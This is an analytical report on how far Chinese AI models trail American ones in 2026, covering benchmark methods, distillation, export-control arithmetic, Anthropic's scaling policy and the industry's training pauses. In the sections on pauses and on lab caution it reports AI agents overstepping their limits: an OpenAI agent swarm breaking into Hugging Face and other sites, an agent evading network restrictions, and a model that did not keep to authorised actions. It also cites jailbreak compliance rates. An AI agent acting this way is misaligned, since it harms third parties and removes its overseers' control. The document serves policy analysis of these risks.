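Beijing's travel limits also have mixed effects. They keep established engineers in China, but the Business Times report suggests that ambitious people may respond by going abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. Chinese researchers in the United States may also hesitate to accept a senior job in China if they might need permission to leave again.

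## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

Estimates made in 2026 of how far the best Chinese models trail American ones range from about six weeks to nine months. They differ mostly because they rely on different tests, and partly because of who made them.

### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, it estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% and how steeply scores rise with capability. It then assigns each model the capability level that best fits all its scores. Unlike a plain average, this method accounts for differences in difficulty and works when a model has not been tested on every benchmark. On this scale GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

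To express the gap in months, Epoch AI works as follows:

1. For each country, it lists the models that had the country's highest score when they came out.
2. It drops the first model on each list, because its data begin in January 2023 and those two models were probably not at the true frontier.
3. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal.
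4. The time since that date is the day's gap.

The average gap since 2023 is seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The gap grows by a day every day until a strong Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly, so any single measurement depends heavily on when models are released.

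The gap between the same models can also differ depending on whether it is measured in points or in months. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. It came out in April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, so the method above puts it five months behind. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released a model that scored nearly eight points more. The American frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate eight points take almost seven months. The two measures differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by more than three points in one day, and a Chinese model that lands just below such a jump is several points behind a level the Americans reached only recently.

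Individual scores are uncertain too. Kimi K2.6's range is 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom, it would have trailed by more than eight months, and at the top it would have beaten every American model then in the table. The gap is probably less uncertain than this range implies, because the ranges for American models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that the models share much of the error.

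Epoch AI dates models by public release, which ChinaTalk estimates understates the American lead by about two months. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. For example, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A leader who wants time for caution has more reason to care about how long China will need to match today's best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) put the gap at about five months by the backward-looking measure. Extending the trend lines, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement,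 with a range of about nine to 14 months. The forecast assumes that Chinese progress continues in a straight line, which a new chip rule or a breakthrough could change.

### Why other measures disagree

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. It found the model level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4, which was less than two months old. CAISI's use of private tests is a good reason to trust its result more than DeepSeek's, because a developer cannot train a model for questions it has never seen. But CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, and outsiders can't check its tests.

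Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, shows how much the choice of tests matters. scaling01 measured its lag on two indexes within days of its release:

| Index | Lag behind American models of the same score | Lag from the long-run trend |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (the blogger's preliminary calculation) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

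Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives 58% of the weight in its index to coding and to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. Kimi K3 is very good at both. But it did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks made the model look even better. Two-thirds of them tested vision or agents, and none tested the handling of long documents or safety-relevant skills such as hacking.

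The US and British governments assessed Kimi K3 on those hacking skills. Chris McGuire told CFR that they found it closer to six months behind American models, although Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best. So the same model could be six weeks behind in the skills its makers had worked on but six months behind in hacking, which worries governments.

The gap sounds much smaller in Stanford University's AI Index. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) reports that the index found the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464.

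The percentage means very little because these ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any vote changing. The 39-point difference is more informative because, on the usual scale for such ratings, it means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

Voters preferred GPT-5 to its smaller sibling GPT-5 mini by the same margin, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Those two models are four to six points apart on the ECI, or four to five months at the frontier's usual rate of progress. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that the 2.7% gap on Arena and Epoch AI's estimates in months describe gaps of similar size. Votes also depend on tone and layout, and many questions are too easy to distinguish two good models.

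Estimates from the autumn of 2026 mostly put Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article also forecasts that the gap might reach nine months with tighter controls and less distillation. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts China's best models six and a half months behind. Mozilla's September estimate, for open-weight models, was only three to six months.

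### The trend under each measure

| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 17.5 percentage points, end of 2023 | 0.3 points, 2024 | Almost closed |
| Epoch AI's index | 14 months, May 2024 | 6 to 7 months, autumn 2026 | Much narrower, mostly by early 2025 |
| Votes on Arena | 5 rating points, February 2025 | 39 points, March 2026 | Wider |
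| Artificial Analysis | Fairly steady until spring 2026 | About 1.5 months, July 2026; 18 index points, November 2026 | Narrower, then wider |
| Cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | 6 to 10 months, most of 2025 | 4 to 7 months, mid-2026 | Narrower |
| CAISI's tests | Smaller, according to CAISI | 8 months, spring 2026 | Wider |

The MMLU figures come from Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, and the British ones from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. MMLU greatly exaggerates how fast China caught up, because by 2024 the best models from both countries were near the top of the test, so their scores could not differ much. The change at Artificial Analysis in November is partly due to the company having just revised its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one of how often a model makes things up. But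 American companies had also released much stronger models since July.

None of these series can show how the October 2022 controls affected the gap. Epoch AI's data begin three months after the controls, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. The gap narrowed a lot in 2024, while the controls were in force, as the provocation claim predicts. But it would also have narrowed if Chinese companies had started late, after ChatGPT, and then caught up with a product they could study. The controls still let Nvidia sell them the H800 for most of 2023.

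The record since early 2025 fits neither side of the argument well. If controls steadily made Chinese labs better, the gap should have kept closing, but on the broadest index it did not. If controls steadily held those labs back, the gap should have clearly widened before now. Epoch AI's guess is that the ratio of compute between the two countries has stayed about the same, and that the gap has too. CAISI does see a change, and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has also said that the gap might really be widening.

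### Distillation and its share of China's progress

The most common explanation for the small gap is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The practice is often legitimate. For example, Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions (CNAS, 2026), and OpenAI offers customers tools for distillation. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission.

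Copying a stronger model saves compute because the follower can skip much of the trial and error. Frontier models have no stronger model to copy, so they learn new skills by attempting a problem many times and being rewarded for success. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now spend more than half their compute on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A model that trains on finished solutions gets some of the benefit with a fraction of the compute. In one study, a small DeepSeek model improved its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model.

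A model's size limits how much it can learn through distillation. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, into smaller models, one that used 32 billion scored 73% on a mathematics contest, close to R1's 80%. Another with 1.5 billion scored 29%. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers targeted and worse elsewhere, and that learning to reason across many kinds of task still takes large-scale trial and error.

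Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms trying to copy its models had collected more than 180 million messages from them in five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the complaint, and the number of messages doesn't measure how much the firms learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined an earlier Anthropic disclosure of what three Chinese developers had used Claude for, and judged the actual impact "very mixed". Chan told Congress that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain what Chinese labs have achieved.

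Three estimates of its effect are roughly compatible:

- The Institute for Progress (IFP), whose calculation ChinaTalk summarises, thinks distillation gives Chinese labs back about 6.5 months of a 13-month lead.
- Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without it.
- Epoch AI guesses that it lets a lab match broad frontier capabilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

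IFP based its figure on a few experiments with DeepSeek's R1 and similar evidence. ChinaTalk calls this evidence scarce and also thinks a follower gains from more than distillation. For instance, specialised training data can cost a tenth as much a few months after a leading lab has paid full price.

American companies have begun to make it harder for Chinese labs to distil their models. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says its defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. Coding will be the hardest skill to protect, because customers see every action a model takes when it edits files and runs tests on their computers. A Chinese lab can train on those actions and check the code by running it.

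### How much efficiency would cancel a control

IFP's estimate can be used to calculate how strong the provocation effect would have to be to shrink the lead. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. This calculation relies on that one estimate and assumes that every doubling is worth the same.

Suppose a new control halves the compute available to Chinese labs. If nothing else changes, the American lead grows by 3.25 months. If the shortage also pushes Chinese engineers to get more out of each chip, the lead grows by less:

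| Efficiency gain caused by the shortage | Chinese effective compute, compared with before | Change in the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.25 months longer |
| 1.2-fold | 60% | 2.4 months longer |
| 1.4-fold | 70% | 1.7 months longer |
| 2-fold | 100% | No change |
| 3-fold | 150% | 1.9 months shorter |

Even a substantial gain of 1.4-fold would leave the control with about half its effect. A twofold gain would cancel it, and only a larger gain would make the control backfire. A 1.25-fold gain would cancel a weaker control that removed a fifth of Chinese compute.

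A more efficient method narrows the gap because of export controls only if Chinese labs would not have found it without the controls and American labs do not adopt it too. Most of the methods that made DeepSeek's V3 cheap to train fail one of these conditions, because mixture of experts is older than the controls and DeepSeek published the rest, so American labs could use them.

Distillation meets the second condition, because the leader has no better model to distil. On IFP's figures, it is worth two doublings of effective compute, a fourfold gain. If chip shortages were the reason Chinese labs distil, a control that halved their compute would have backfired. But distillation is cheaper than trial and error for any lab that is behind, whether or not it is short of chips. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that faces no export controls, used it to develop Olmo 3. Chinese labs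 with twice as many chips would almost certainly still distil. Chip shortages may have led them to distil more, and only that increase belongs to the provocation effect.

Distillation also changes how much of a control's effect appears in benchmark scores. If distillation always recovers half of the lead, halving Chinese compute adds only about 1.6 months to the measured gap, but if it recovers a fixed 6.5 months, the measured gap grows by the full 3.25 months. The break-even point is a twofold gain in both cases.

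### Estimating the gap without controls

To apply this arithmetic to the controls, one would need to know how much compute Chinese labs would have had without them. IFP's 16-fold ratio describes the world with controls, including their leaks. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that the controls "substantially slowed" China but gives no estimate in months. It also points out that a company can usually gather enough chips for one important training run, so controls hurt a country's whole AI industry more than they hurt its best model. Their effect is therefore hardest to see in the gap between the best models.

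Spending gives a rough estimate of what the compute ratio would be without export controls. Live Trading News cites a Goldman Sachs projection that America's five largest cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's four largest internet companies, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If Chinese firms could buy the same chips at the same prices, and money were the only limit, the compute ratio might be 7.5 instead of 16. By the arithmetic above, the lead before distillation would then be about 9.5 months instead of 13. The controls would therefore have added about 3.5 months to the lead, or under two if distillation closes half the gap.

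On those numbers, the controls would have narrowed the gap only if the chip shortage had made Chinese labs more than about twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, in ways that American labs could not copy. Nothing in DeepSeek's history suggests a gain of that kind and size. But the spending figures are a poor proxy for compute, because they include buildings and power and cover different companies from the ones IFP compared. Chinese firms would also probably have spent more if they could have bought better chips, which would make the controls' effect larger. These estimates also leave out the controls' slower effect on China's chip industry, which could narrow the gap in the 2030s.

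IFP has also estimated the opposite case, in which the controls work perfectly. With no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would mean a lead of 14 to 18 months before accounting for distillation. This ratio is only loosely comparable to the 16-fold figure, because it counts one year's new chips, while the 16-fold figure also counts older and rented ones. The result falls within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because both estimates assume that compute decides who leads.

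A comparison with Europe weakens that assumption somewhat. France's Mistral, which the controls do not restrict, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index with its Medium 3 model of May 2025, while an Alibaba model from eight days earlier scored 139.4. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and Mistral has less money than Alibaba. Still, the unrestricted lab was no closer to the frontier than the restricted one, so talent, money and domestic competition must explain much of why the Chinese gap is small. Those would have helped Chinese labs without the controls too, so the gap in that case could have been much smaller than seven months.

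The changes of autumn 2026 may allow a better estimate. The remote-access rule overlapped with the crackdown on distillation, so a wider gap in 2027 would not by itself show which had caused it. But Moonshot depends much more on rented chips than Alibaba does, while both lose access to distilled data. The loss of chips is the likelier cause if Moonshot falls behind Alibaba, and the loss of distilled data is likelier if both fall behind American models at a similar rate.

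## Whether the lead over China has bought safety

The American lead of about half a year makes people safer only if developers use some of that time to proceed more cautiously. By the end of 2026, company policies, several pauses in training, and the first steps towards official talks with Beijing provided some evidence on whether they do.

### Why a close rival might discourage caution

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that if Chinese labs catch up or come close, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing. Governments may also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has reasoned this way. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts".

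Anthropic's argument is a forecast and includes no example of an American company rushing out a model because of a Chinese one. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses the company of taking such beliefs on faith.

Amodei's September essay applies the same reasoning to a deliberate slowdown. His reasons for slowing now are that AI has begun to help build its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. But he thinks American companies can slow only as much as their lead allows. If they slow more than that, in Kumari's paraphrase, Chinese projects could move ahead and endanger national security.

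Amodei's essay also says that calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense, because models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, and researchers would have had little to study. If he is right, the American lead could have done little for alignment between 2022 and 2025, and the fair test of the controls is what companies do with the lead from 2026 onwards.

However, he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers, while the measures he wants against China, such as tighter chip controls and better protection against theft, would by his account widen the lead over three to five years. Developers therefore have only today's lead to deal with the nearest danger, and it is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. A slowdown could last longer than the lead only if it also slowed the Chinese labs that learn from American models.

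### A pledge that depends on a lead

Anthropic has written the idea of a safety margin into its own rules. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, included a promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with promises that depend on its competitors. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out three cases:

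| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall level of safety | Yes, until it does |
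| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "highly capable" means roughly a system that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that doubles the pace of AI progress.

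In the first case, Anthropic would use its lead to be cautious, but only until the lead ran out. This resembles the leader in the Oxford race model, which takes more precautions as its lead grows. But Anthropic's rule is either on or off, and the appendix gives no figure for what counts as a significant lead.

The appendix does not name China, and the competitor can be anyone. A chip export rule that set Chinese labs back by two years would therefore not trigger the promise if OpenAI or Google were a few weeks behind Anthropic. Under this policy, the lead over China could become a safety margin only if Anthropic were also far ahead of its American competitors. Otherwise the American companies would have to agree to hold back together, which is the second step of Amodei's September plan and, he says, would need government support.

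Anthropic's reason for the change also concerns competitors in general. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments when competitors are "blazing ahead". In July Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but said it was likely enough to prepare for. According to the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite had argued for it for about a year. So the company gave up its unconditional promise because of a race it expected, before any competitor had forced it to choose.

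### The pauses of 2026

Companies did hold back work in 2026, several times in two months:

- 18 August: OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- 31 August: Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
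- 25 September: By this date OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and testing, and any use of tools, for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces this to an agent that had evaded network restrictions five days earlier.
- 28 September: Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

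The reported reasons for the pauses all concern the companies' own models, and none involves China as a reason for or against pausing. On the broadest measures, the best Chinese models were then six to seven months behind, so a two-week pause used up less than a tenth of the gap. That doesn't show that the gap made the pauses possible, because a company with no lead might also stop training after its agents had broken into someone else's computers.

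OpenAI did not lead even its American competitors at the time, at least commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote on 17 September that Anthropic was winning the race against OpenAI. OpenAI paused anyway, which counts against the view that a close rival prevents caution. But this is only one company's decision after a frightening summer, and Anthropic had just held back some of its own work, which reduced the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

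China comes up when people discuss a longer slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's condition that slowing down must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In July, staff at several leading companies had signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace frontier AI development, and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. By November the companies had taken only smaller steps. Anthropic, for instance, had begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, which improves oversight but uses up hardly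 any of the lead.

### Where months of lead have helped

Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and combine software flaws by itself, is probably the best example of a lead improving safety. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected partners instead of the public. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. If a Chinese developer matches the model in about March 2027, as one forecast predicts, defenders will have had most of a year to repair their software. They would have had no time to do so if a Chinese lab had already matched the model in April and published its weights.

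These are Anthropic's own figures, and an American competitor with a similar model could have used up the same months. The episode also frightened Beijing. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports Chinese concern that Mythos could be used as a weapon against China, and a Chinese security analyst whom Anthropic quotes compared it to a Gatling gun facing swords. The lead therefore gave defenders more time, but it also gave China a reason to move faster.

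Withholding a model from the public protects people against its misuse. It does much less about the danger that most worried Amodei in September, because companies use their models internally long before they release them. The summer's break-ins happened while OpenAI's agents were in test environments. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that a lead is worth little if a foreign state can steal the model, and that leading companies are not on course to prevent such theft. He considers time to improve security one of the main benefits of slowing down.

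Parrack also suggests measuring the lead in chips instead of months. He estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. He estimates that this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. On these figures, the American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29% of its compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety work, security and customers.

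If that is right, American companies could be much more cautious than a half-year lead suggests, and chip controls directly protect that margin. But Parrack is only describing an option the companies have. OpenAI's setbacks came from accidents and, by his estimate, delayed it by weeks to months. He thinks a steadier pace might have avoided them without slowing the company down.

### Race language as an argument against rules

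Critics say that pursuing a lead makes AI less safe, because officials and companies cite the race whenever someone proposes a rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risks. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that giving up safeguards doesn't deliver that security, because rivals catch up within months and the safeguards are not restored.

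The record of what American officials said and did is mixed:

| Date | Who | What they said or did | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | President Trump | Issued an order dismissing existing AI safeguards | They threatened "American technological leadership" |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President Vance, in Paris | Warned against "excessive regulation" | It could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" |
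| 22 May 2025 | House of Representatives | Passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which never became law | Supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race to China |
| September 2026 | President Trump | Rejected new guardrails and called warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" | The need to stay ahead of China |

Vance spoke about authoritarian governments in the same speech, but the reason he gave for opposing regulation was commercial. An official who believes that rules hurt business would resist them with or without China, so the race explains only part of this resistance. Its influence is clearest in the proposed ban on state rules and Trump's reply to Amodei. Companies also argue from competition with China. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

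Abiri and Anthropic both think that fear of China makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic would reduce that fear by widening the lead. But American companies were already citing China as a reason not to regulate soon after 2017, years before any Chinese model came close to the best American ones, so they will probably keep doing so even if the lead grows again.

Abiri's evidence that leads vanish is weaker. He notes that the gap shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, but the same kind of comparison made the Arena gap look tiny. Measured in months, the gap has hardly closed since early 2025. Still, a lead of half a year is short enough to support his main point, that such a lead is a poor reason to give up a safeguard permanently.

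Most proposed rules would shorten the lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%. If that means losing 2% of compute, the lead would shrink by about three days, based on the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months for each doubling of compute. A rule that delayed every release by months could shorten it much more.

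Talk of a race with China has not ruled out every safeguard. On 29 September 2026, about two weeks after dismissing Amodei's warnings, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies. The companies agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Because the accord is voluntary, it shows that the administration will accept safeguards companies choose, but not that it will require any.

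### Whether the controls blocked talks on safety

The United States and China agreed to talk about AI despite American export controls, which suggests that the controls did not destroy the trust that safety cooperation needs. At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on what the White House called the "risks and benefits" of AI. Washington also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The controls had then been in force for almost four years, and the American lead was far short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

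So the controls did not prevent talks, and talks did not need a commanding lead. But the agreement is only to exchange views, which is weaker than any of the deals Amodei's essay describes. As Kumari summarises it, the essay starts with bans on certain dangerous uses, then moves up to joint testing for acute risks, a world standards body, and finally limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei thinks any such deal would need strong verification, unless it were so limited that cheating brought no decisive military advantage.

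The controls may matter more at the government level. Amodei asked for a slowdown and for tighter chip controls in the same essay, which made it easy for Beijing to treat the safety proposal as part of the pressure on China. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, quotes Global Times as calling the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". According to the Straits Times article, Beijing also called the essay "fearmongering" and accused American labs of "malicious competition". China might have rejected a slowdown proposed by an American company even without the request for tighter controls, since a slowdown that preserves the current order benefits whoever is ahead.

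The remote-access rule of 16 November was a harder test, because it came less than two months after the summit. Beijing protested but kept its mineral ban suspended. In his November essay, Amodei still applauded the steps towards an incident hotline and wanted Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping the controls. The governments were due to hold their next exchange on AI by November, but neither seems to have published any results. If the talks survive the new chip rule but produce nothing, both sides of the argument could cite them, since the controls would not have stopped the talks but no one would be safer for having held them.

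Anthropic claims that safety talks go best when the United States has a large lead. Fear gives a rival a reason to talk, and Beijing's worry about Mythos may have helped persuade it to negotiate. But the same fear also gives Beijing a reason to build an equivalent, and one agreement is not enough to tell which motive is stronger.

### How careful Chinese laboratories are

A narrow gap is more dangerous if the follower takes fewer precautions, and the limited evidence suggests that Chinese labs do less to prevent misuse. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. None had disclosed tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When CAISI, the American government's testing body, used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied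 with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was far more likely than leading American models to answer CBRN-related requests.

Anthropic and CAISI both have a stake in the comparison, and a lab that publishes few results may still test privately. But the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, and Chinese labs also tend to release their models sooner, as ChinaTalk noted. Anthropic acknowledges that more and more researchers in Chinese labs worry about safety, although it sees little effect on practice so far. If talk of a race weakens those researchers' position, as one participant complained in Shanghai in 2025, it reduces safety in China, where there is already less of it.

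Open weights make this worse, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Once a Chinese lab publishes a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, it no longer matters how carefully Anthropic guarded its own. Defenders have until then to prepare, and the controls could extend that time by lengthening the gap or shorten it by provoking China into catching up sooner. Anthropic notes that Chinese labs have started to keep their best models to themselves, which would delay the models' spread.

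Tests of refusals don't measure whether a developer can control its own agents, and the leader's record on that is poor. Parrack lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at a Medicare statistics portal and an Australian state's parks app, among others, and OpenAI has warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. Chinese labs may be no better, but they publish too little for anyone to tell. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that a US lead is safer than a Chinese one when it comes to misuse, but almost none when it comes to loss of control, the danger for which Amodei wants the extra time.
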